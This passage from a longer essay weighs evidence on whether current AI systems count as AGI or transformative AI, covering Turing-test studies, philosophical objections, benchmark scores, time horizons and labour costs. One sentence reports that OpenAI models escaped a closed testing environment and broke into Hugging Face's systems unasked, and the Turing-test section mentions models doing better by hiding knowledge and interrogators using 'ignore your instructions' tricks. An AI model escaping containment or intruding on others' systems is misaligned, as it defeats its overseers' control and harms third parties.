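The best evidence for the Turing-test level comes from Jones and Bergen's 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. (This is Benjamin Bergen; Leon Bergen co-wrote the *Nature* article.) In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and then say which was which. Jones and Bergen ran this version of the test, whereas some recent studies had used an easier one in which the interrogator talks to only the person or only the machine.

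The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. There were 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages. If interrogators couldn't tell the difference, they would choose the machine about half the time.

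Some of the models received a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The others were told little more than to convince the interrogator that they were human.

| System | Chosen as the human | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
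| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a poor imitation of a human. The interrogators usually did, but when GPT-4.5 used the persona, they picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

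The table is also a good reason not to treat the test as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5 did twice as well with the persona, but a few instructions about slang can't have doubled its intelligence. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it can write programs and ELIZA can't. Interrogators mostly made small talk and judged the witnesses' style. They were most accurate when they said something strange or used a trick such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions. A witness who didn't know something was more likely to be human, so a model could do better by hiding what it knew.

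Jones and Bergen say the test basically measures substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. That matters for fraud and for jobs that consist of conversation. Chen and colleagues' argument would be only slightly weaker without this evidence, since it depends mainly on the expert level.

### Answers to the usual objections

Critics of language models list many things the models supposedly lack. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes several of Chen and colleagues' answers to these criticisms, and philosophers replied in the comments.

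A familiar objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data and must fail on anything truly new. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) defended a version of this, arguing that models can interpolate, or fill gaps between examples they have seen, but can't extrapolate beyond them. The commenter conceded that most of what people do, including in science, is interpolation. The objection would therefore exclude most human work too. Another commenter pointed out that the distinction is hard to apply to language models, because they represent inputs with so many variables that almost any new input differs from all the training examples in some respect.

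Chen and colleagues reject the objection that models have no picture of the physical world. They argue that a "world model" requires only the ability to say what would happen if things were different. Someone who can say what would happen if a glass fell on a pillow instead of a stone floor has such a model, at least for glasses. Ali Hasan noted on Daily Nous that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person in a room follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese correctly without understanding any Chinese. The room would have a world model under Chen and colleagues' criterion, which Searle's supporters would take as a reason to reject the criterion.

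Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't set their own goals and mostly act when a user asks. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer questions to count as wise. Will Conner thought this argument was too hasty. Conner suggested it is plausible to require that a general intelligence can transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them flexibly. Nearly every adult meets this requirement, so it doesn't hold machines to a special standard.

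Conner added that language models would be incapable of this even in principle, which now looks doubtful. Fried (2026) writes in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to. This suggests that agents can adopt new intermediate goals, though it doesn't prove that they have lasting aims of their own.

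Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence does not require a body. They say we would call an alien intelligent even if it could communicate only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical disability did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story replied that this changes the subject from general intelligence to intelligence. Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence concerns the tasks humans can do, and some cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, so an alien without a body might be highly intelligent but lack general intelligence in that sense. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

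Models also state falsehoods confidently. Chen and colleagues answer that people have false memories and biases, and often assert them just as confidently. This is true, but a commenter on Daily Nous thought that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of their answers are shaky, while a language model's errors are much less predictable. Testers could measure this difference by checking whether the answers each identifies as shaky contain more mistakes. On the commenter's view, how often a system makes mistakes matters less than whether it can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

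Chen and colleagues' answer on learning is the least convincing. Language models need far more data than children do, but Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but the faster learner would probably also pick up a new game more quickly, and general intelligence is supposed to help with new tasks. Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is based on the efficiency of learning, would rank the faster learner much higher.

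### Whether behaviour can be enough

Some critics think the whole method is wrong. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could do any task that involves typed questions and answers. The table would list a good reply for every way the conversation could have gone so far. It would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent.

No such table could exist. If the interrogator typed only 40 words, each chosen from 100 possibilities, the table would need 100⁴⁰ = 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin considers this irrelevant because the example is about what "intelligence" means. That is a correct reply to anyone who *defines* intelligence as behaviour. But Chen and colleagues use behaviour mainly as evidence of intelligence, so the table's size matters to their argument. A real system is far too small to store all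 the answers, so something else must explain why it gives good ones.

Maudlin's other argument is better. A shopper who sees an apple normally assumes somebody grew it. If the shopper learns that skilled people have been making fake fruit and selling it nearby, the apple's appearance is no longer enough to show that somebody grew it. Similarly, engineers trained language models on an enormous amount of human writing to produce similar writing, so we have reason to expect humanlike answers whether or not the models are intelligent.

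This doesn't exclude people, and it isn't prejudice. But the same reasoning implies that some behaviour is stronger evidence than other behaviour. Imitation is a much better explanation for a fluent essay on *Hamlet* than for success at a problem whose solution nobody had written down. Maudlin says output alone could never convince him, but someone who accepts the argument about fruit could still be persuaded by enough success on tasks with nothing to copy.

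*Nature* later published two replies to Chen and colleagues, one of them by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of that reply on Marcus's newsletter, argues that Chen and colleagues have weakened the definition of AGI. The term originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of situations, including unfamiliar ones. High scores on well-known tests are weak evidence of that, especially since developers often train models on the tests themselves or on similar material.

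They compare language models to pigeons that psychologists trained in the 1960s to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons also succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they could reason flexibly about people. They also describe a more recent study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models gave confident answers.

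Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that similar behaviour "provides no insight" into whether the underlying processes support things like judgement and reliable generalisation. But the definition they cite approvingly, by Legg and Hutter, scores an agent entirely on the rewards it collects, so any two agents that behaved identically would get the same score. The news study by Quattrociocchi and colleagues also measures behaviour, since it compares what people and models said about their confidence and their reasons. Their evidence supports the more modest conclusion that we should test behaviour much more widely and under less familiar conditions.

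The objection is fair in that form. Most people can cope with small changes to a task they know well, so the requirement wouldn't exclude them, and a machine could meet it. But some of the supporting evidence now looks weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed the mathematical results of early 2026 as mostly quick searches through existing techniques, applied in some cases to problems that were just obscure. Neither description fits a proof about Navier–Stokes. They also cite low estimates of AI's effect on productivity, but those estimates depend on how AI is used as well as on what it can do.

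In the other reply, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that people and language models are not comparable "black boxes". Vannacci argues that we attribute intelligence to people partly because we have no other explanation for what they do, but we do have another explanation for language models, since engineers built them to predict text statistically. Vannacci concludes that establishing AGI would require evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for a system's behaviour.

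Oddly, this standard implies that if neuroscientists worked out exactly how the brain produces thought, we would no longer need to call anyone intelligent, because we would have a sufficient explanation of human behaviour. Vannacci could answer that people remain intelligent whatever we discover, because the concept comes from them. But then the standard applies only to machines, and it is hard to see how any machine could meet it, since engineers always know roughly how the machines they build work. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but on this standard no behaviour seems able to show that it exists.

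Text prediction also explains less than Vannacci suggests. A model predicts text both when it gets a proof right and when it gets one wrong, so text prediction can't explain the difference. Leon Bergen says we have built highly capable systems without understanding why we succeeded.

A commenter on Leiter Reports pointed to another asymmetry, in resources. Language models have huge memories and use a great deal of energy, so the commenter likened comparing them with people to firing a projectile from a cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. The commenter proposed comparing a machine with a person who uses the same energy and space. This is a reasonable test of efficiency, but as a test of intelligence it would imply that a model becomes more intelligent whenever someone runs it on a more efficient chip, even if its answers stay the same.

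### OpenAI's "AGI era"

Greg Brockman's comments at the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026 were more tentative than the headlines. He said that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler, and that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *Reaching AGI* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as leaving it to "the reader to decide" whether Astra qualifies, before saying that he personally thought it did. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

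Thompson (2026) interviewed Brockman before the launch (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). In *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, a Chinese summary of that interview, 卜 reports Brockman as saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He was describing a period and wasn't sure which model began it.

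Brockman particularly emphasized Astra's ability to use a computer. Earlier agents often needed a special connector for each program, whereas Astra can operate ordinary software directly. Fried reports that in OpenAI's video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI says Astra can also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. These tasks are better evidence of breadth than another mathematics score because they resemble what people do all day. But a demonstration shows only that the system succeeded on camera, and Fried noted that it was not yet clear how well Astra would handle such tasks without critical errors.

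A few days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO, wrote that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents. Huang's commercial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make his claim false.

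Experts objected on different grounds. Toby Walsh told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. Rebecca Johnson said nobody could establish that Astra is AGI, because the term has no stable definition. She also asked why general intelligence should be defined by economic value, which depends on wages, laws and what societies choose to reward. Walsh's position is easier to test, but if Johnson is right, nobody can establish that Astra is not AGI either.

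Although Marcus co-authored a reply to Chen and colleagues, his *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called the model "pretty impressive" and said that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He still expected it to have plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to perform best where answers are easy to verify.

Artificial Analysis' test results give no reason to think that AGI began with GPT-6 Astra. If Astra had crossed a threshold that earlier models had not, we might expect it to stand out from them in general tests. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it scored 61 on an index that combines many benchmarks, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On a separate index for coding agents, Astra scored 67 and Fable 5.1 scored 70. Astra did use far less text than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach its answers,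 but anyone who calls Astra an AGI should probably say the same of several other models.

### Astra on the proposed tests of AGI

The AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, noting that none of them is generally accepted. Turing's imitation game is the oldest. A system passes the Lovelace Test if it creates something that its designers can't account for. In the Coffee Test, associated with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test requires machines to do the jobs people do for a living. The list also includes ten tasks that Marcus chose with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

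Astra hasn't taken many of these tests. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society cites only evidence from earlier GPT models. The 73% in Jones and Bergen's experiment, for instance, belongs to GPT-4.5. It would be surprising if Astra did worse with a similar prompt, but that is a prediction. Astra's own results come mostly from benchmarks that OpenAI reported:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra |
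|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating office work | 41.4% |

The two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from the two harnesses described earlier, and they differ because Astra could remember more in one than in the other. Suppose Astra has worked out that one button rotates a wheel, partly tested an idea about a second button, and rejected an idea about a third. In the standard harness, if it writes down only the first discovery, it must repeat the rest of the work, and the extra moves lower its score. The other harness preserves all its reasoning, so Astra can continue from where it was.

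A human player keeps a train of thought from one move to the next without special software, so the 99.9% score is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The 62.7% score is also useful because it measures how well Astra judges what it will need to remember, a skill employees need when they work on something for months.

Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of the levels, and ARC Prize found that it wrote compact symbolic descriptions of how each game worked. Marcus, who has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs such models of the world, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", but said we don't know how robust the ability is. These results also weaken the objection that language models learn too slowly to be intelligent, because Astra, however much training it needed, can now learn a new game of this type in fewer moves than most people.

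ARC Prize's warning that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI still makes sense, because a test like this is much better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it. People can learn these games, so a system that can't is missing something people have. But the games use only some human abilities, so doing well on them doesn't show that a system has the rest. Walsh says the games measure fluid intelligence and the ability to adapt efficiently, and doubts there will ever be a single test for something general. Several companies' models now score near the maximum, so the test can also no longer distinguish between the best systems.

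The scores for computer use and office work are lower, although these are the abilities that Brockman emphasised. Astra failed more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0 and well over half of those on AutomationBench. We would need to compare these figures with people's scores on the same tasks to conclude that Astra is worse than an office worker, but they don't support the claim that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is how OpenAI's charter defines AGI. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) says that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark for professional work.

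The Navier–Stokes proof cannot offset Astra's failures at office work, because OpenAI's stronger internal model produced it. The proof would be evidence that OpenAI *has* an AGI, but anyone claiming that would also need to show that the internal model can do the office work.

### What divides the two sides

Huxiu argues that the disagreement over whether AGI exists is evidence that it does not, because people would have stopped arguing if AI had crossed the threshold. That would follow only if everyone meant the same thing by "AGI", and Chen and colleagues use the term differently from their critics.

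Chen and colleagues have the better argument on breadth. Astra's abilities range from tax forms to number theory, a much wider range than any one person's. Isolated failures are weak evidence against general intelligence. Walsh is probably right that an eight-year-old can do some trivial thing that Astra can't, but eight-year-olds can also do things that many professors can't, such as turn a cartwheel or play a video game. Failures matter more if they are common or if other abilities depend on the missing one.

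The evidence on reliability supports the critics. Huxiu reports that Astra can work unaided for 12 hours when the required success rate is 50%, but for only 70 minutes when it is 80%. It also describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco on its own, fell behind on the rent, approved requests for leave indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in the first four months. Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability, which we don't expect of people. That complaint is fair, but we still hold people to quite a high standard, such as expecting a shop manager to pay the rent, and current systems don't seem to meet it over long periods.

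Learning on the job is a related problem. According to Huxiu, Astra invents useful notation for one task and then discards it, so what it learned doesn't accumulate. A new employee might be slower than Astra on the first day but much more useful after a year. Some of what employees learn is hard to find in writing. A contributor to Leiter Reports says that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because training on published opinions gives them little information about the unwritten reasons behind many decisions. Whether giving a model records of its earlier work counts as learning depends on whether AGI is defined as a property of the model or of the whole system.

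Whether AGI requires physical skill depends mostly on the definition used. Both sides agree that Astra can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. If "general" includes physical work, then AGI doesn't exist yet, but most recent definitions cover only cognitive tasks.

These four disputes are about what systems can do, so better systems could end them. AGI arguably exists now under a definition that requires only broad ability at the level of an individual person, but not under one that also requires the reliability and lasting learning of an ordinary employee, though developers are working on both. The dispute about inner workings is different because Maudlin would still say that behaviour alone didn't prove a system was intelligent, even if it ran the shop at a profit for ten years and learned the trade as it went. His objection would hardly matter to an employer or a government deciding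 what to do about such a system.

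## Can today's AI do what the definition of transformative AI requires?

Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to cover systems that lack many human abilities. Current systems could therefore be transformative even though their unreliability and poor memory keep them from meeting the stricter definitions of AGI. Some people think they are already good enough and only need to be used more widely.

Nisan Stiennon, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in January 2026 that existing AI was "already powerful enough to greatly transform the economy, politics and daily life". He argued that if everyone stopped improving the models, the changes already under way would still transform the world over a period of years, as smartphones and the internet did.

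Growth in the leading economies stayed roughly steady while smartphones and the internet spread, so Stiennon could be right about the AI of January 2026 and its effects could still fall well short of the industrial revolution's. He expects something much larger "sometime in the next 10 years": AI that outperforms any human at most economically and strategically significant tasks.

Businesses make a version of this claim too. Microsoft cites the management scholar Ethan Mollick, who argues that firms hold AI back with cautious rules and by forcing it into existing structures. It also cites Brynjolfsson's work on how organisations, more than model quality, determine whether a technology brings benefits. Microsoft sells AI to these firms, so it has an interest in blaming something other than the models. But we can test the claim, because if organisations are the main obstacle, AI should do very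 well when a tester gives it the work directly.

Karnofsky's longer definition is a good standard for such a check, because he wrote it partly to help people judge whether transformative AI existed at a given time. AI qualifies if it meets any one of the definition's three clauses, which concern science, jobs, and AI-centred technology such as surveillance.

### Doing everything that scientists do

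To meet the scientist clause, AI must be able to do on its own everything human scientists do to develop another technology that people eventually credit with a historic transition.

The most impressive evidence comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about one problem in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

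A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was found with AI in November. In December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which is about the statistics of algebraic objects called class groups. A team of AI agents did the work, but the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026).

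A model that proves a theorem from a single prompt is working almost or entirely unaided, but it is doing only part of a scientist's job. Somebody else supplied the problem, and a proof needs no equipment and is either right or wrong. A scientist who wants to develop a much better battery has to decide which weakness of existing batteries to work on, think of a material that might help and make a sample. If the sample fails, they have to work out whether the material is bad or the furnace contaminated it. If it works, somebody still has to find a way to make the material by the tonne. AI may be superb at some of these steps, but the clause covers all of them.

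An AI therefore isn't working "unaided" if a person picks the most promising of its ten proposals, runs the experiment or notices that a result makes no sense. It probably doesn't have to be independent of people in every way. Human scientists get their salaries, laboratories and often their topics from somebody else, so an AI that received a budget and a broad goal could presumably still qualify.

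In *Robin: A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues divided the search for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, between people and several AI agents. The agents read the literature, suggested helping certain cells in the eye to clear away debris, proposed drugs to test and analysed the data. They identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a promising candidate. People carried out the physical experiments, which used cultured cells, and a good result there is far from showing that a drug works in patients. AI has improved greatly since then, but better reasoning alone does not carry out physical experiments or make clinical trials much shorter.

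### AI research on AI

AI research should be easier to automate than biology because most of the experiments are computer programs. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work.

The increase is remarkable, but a 26% share limits how much this could speed up research as a whole. If the figure measures shares of working time, and Claude does its share instantly while the other 74% takes as long as before, research goes about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as earlier models implies a larger effect. If both figures are about right, much of the acceleration probably comes from AI helping with work that people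 still lead. Karnofsky allowed that people and AI might well be faster together, but that isn't evidence that AI can do the work alone.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that measured this kind of help. Researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours of active time to speed up a program for training a model. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain from one change of model, but it came from people and AI working together.

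Choosing good experiments takes judgement, which seems harder to automate than running them. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested this judgement on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Opus 5.5 drew conclusions from the results. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently.

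This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Rising from 1 to 2.3 takes 1.2 doublings, so if that trend was steady, AI matched the best of the experts only three or four months before it reached 2.3. TasteVal is probably the best evidence that AI can now exercise at least some scientific judgement.

Models do less well on other tests of judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest results in November. METR had asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving here too. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline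 above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

These results are compatible with TasteVal, where a researcher starts with a task and tries to make progress on it with few resources. Somebody who designs a new test has to decide what is worth measuring, and nobody can score that decision automatically. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is difficult when success takes months to recognise. It therefore makes sense that AI is better at answering research questions than at choosing them.

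AI also has trouble with long projects. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue and misjudged which information mattered. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

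Even complete automation of AI research would not quite meet the clause by itself, because Karnofsky specified AI that speeds up research on *another* technology, such as a medicine or a source of energy. Better AI might soon do that research, but then only the better AI would meet the clause, even if an earlier AI had designed it.

Current systems probably don't meet the scientist clause. They can do several parts of the job better than nearly anyone, but people still choose most of the problems, do much of the physical work and supervise long projects.

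A system that makes poor choices in a short research task seems unlikely to make good ones in a project lasting years, but there is good reason not to be certain. The clause concerns what AI *could* do, and nobody has given today's best system a robotic laboratory, a large budget and five years without human scientists. METR's conclusion about Mythos 5 is also from June, and Anthropic has introduced two newer versions since. METR's (2026) assessment of the first, Mythos 5.1, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on background trends, so independent evidence is limited.

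### Doing most paid work

To meet the jobs clause, AI must be able to do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, in 2016. It must do them unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes close to testing this directly for freelance work on a computer. It covers 240 projects from experienced freelancers, including animations, floor plans, sound editing and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

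When the benchmark launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best score rose sixfold in less than a year, but Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six.

The failures can be subtle. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5 produced a much better design than earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. In another project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a renovated bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice this.

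An AI judge made too many mistakes to replace the human judges. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while they accepted 6.25%. A business that has to pay someone to find the good work hasn't fully automated the job, so the AI isn't doing it "unaided".

Models score much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reported that expert graders rated the model's work as good as or better than a professional's in 70.9% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The difference probably comes mostly from the kind of work. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, while the index's freelance projects may need several files from specialised design or video programs.

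Neither percentage measures the share of work that AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on these benchmarks would not mean that AI could do a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that involve dealing directly with clients, even though finding out what a client wants can be the hardest part of a job.

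More recently, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI ability. If organisations' slowness to adopt AI were the main obstacle, we would expect the models to have done better, because Epoch studies AI and gave them the work directly.

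### How long a task AI can finish

AI comes closest to doing the whole job in software. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) quotes a description of AI's effect on programming as a "magnitude-9 earthquake".

The best-known measure of this progress is the time horizon. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model has an even chance of completing. The model itself is usually several times faster. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which we can write as

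*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*k*).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes an expert, *T* is the 50% time horizon and *k* measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The figures mentioned earlier for GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, give a *k* of about 0.59. The curve then implies the following:

| Time the task takes an expert | Chance that Astra succeeds |
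|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

On this curve, a system that sometimes finishes a week's work still fails one in 20 five-minute tasks. The first and last rows are extrapolations and could be very inaccurate. METR doesn't publish horizons for 99% success because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and it considers measurements above 16 hours from its older set of tasks unreliable.

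A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can also be reliable on some of them. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in 2025, and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. On tasks close to the 50% horizon in length, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always completed could safely assign it those.

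The evidence that time horizons are growing fast is good, but the estimates of their length are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time barely changed, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Astra's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its scoring decisions.

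Some tenfold increases in the length of tasks AI can complete are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Most importantly for the jobs clause, METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares success on them to the work of a new employee or contractor who knows little about the project, and it warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

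Outside software, how long a task takes people may not be the right measure of its difficulty for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took people longer. They could take minutes to finish some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but failed at tasks a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

Even in software, passing a test is easier than writing code that people want to keep. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

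### What the work costs

AI easily meets the cost condition in some software projects. GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust, a programming language. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the engineer who led most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000. The rewrite took about three and a half months, and the engineer estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

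If the team had six people who each cost $250,000 a year, it would have cost $1.5 million to $3 million. The AI bill plus three and a half months of one engineer's time comes to about $193,000, or 6–13% of that. This leaves out the colleagues who supported the engineer, but AI would be much cheaper even if they doubled the total. The project fails a different condition, because somebody directed the AI throughout.

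AI saves less money when it often fails. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each freelance project. If every attempt used the full amount, a client would pay about $950 for each acceptable result at the AI's 15.8% success rate, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. The actual cost of the attempts is probably lower, since the testers set the limit so that most would stay under it. But the $950 estimate leaves out the cost of finding the acceptable results.

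### How much of the world's work is on a computer

Even a perfect AI would have trouble meeting the jobs clause without a body. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), Dingel and Neiman used surveys of what workers do to identify occupations that can be done entirely from home. They ruled out jobs that involve working outdoors every day, for example. They found that 37% of jobs in the United States could be done from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages.

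If AI could do every one of those jobs, it would still fall short of half on both measures. It would probably fall further short worldwide, because Dingel and Neiman found that people in poorer countries can do a smaller share of jobs from home. The 37% is also a generous estimate of what AI could do, because it includes much of teaching, and a seven-year-old who listens to a teacher on a screen may not listen to a chatbot.

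The answer changes if we count tasks instead of whole jobs. Nurses write up notes and builders prepare quotes, and AI could do these tasks without being able to do the rest of the job. Let *x* be the share of wages in the remaining jobs that pays for such desk work. An AI that did all the desk work in the country would then account for

46% + 54% × *x*

of wages. This passes 50% once *x* is more than about 7.4%, or roughly three hours in a 40-hour week. The estimate quoted earlier, that cognitive work makes up about 60% of the economy by wages, corresponds to an *x* of about 26%.

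| What counts | The most an AI without a body could do | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| US jobs that people can do from home | 37% of jobs | No |
| Wages of those jobs | 46% of wages | No |
| Desk work in every job, if *x* is 10% | 51% of wages | Just |
| Desk work in every job, if *x* is 26% | 60% of wages | Yes |

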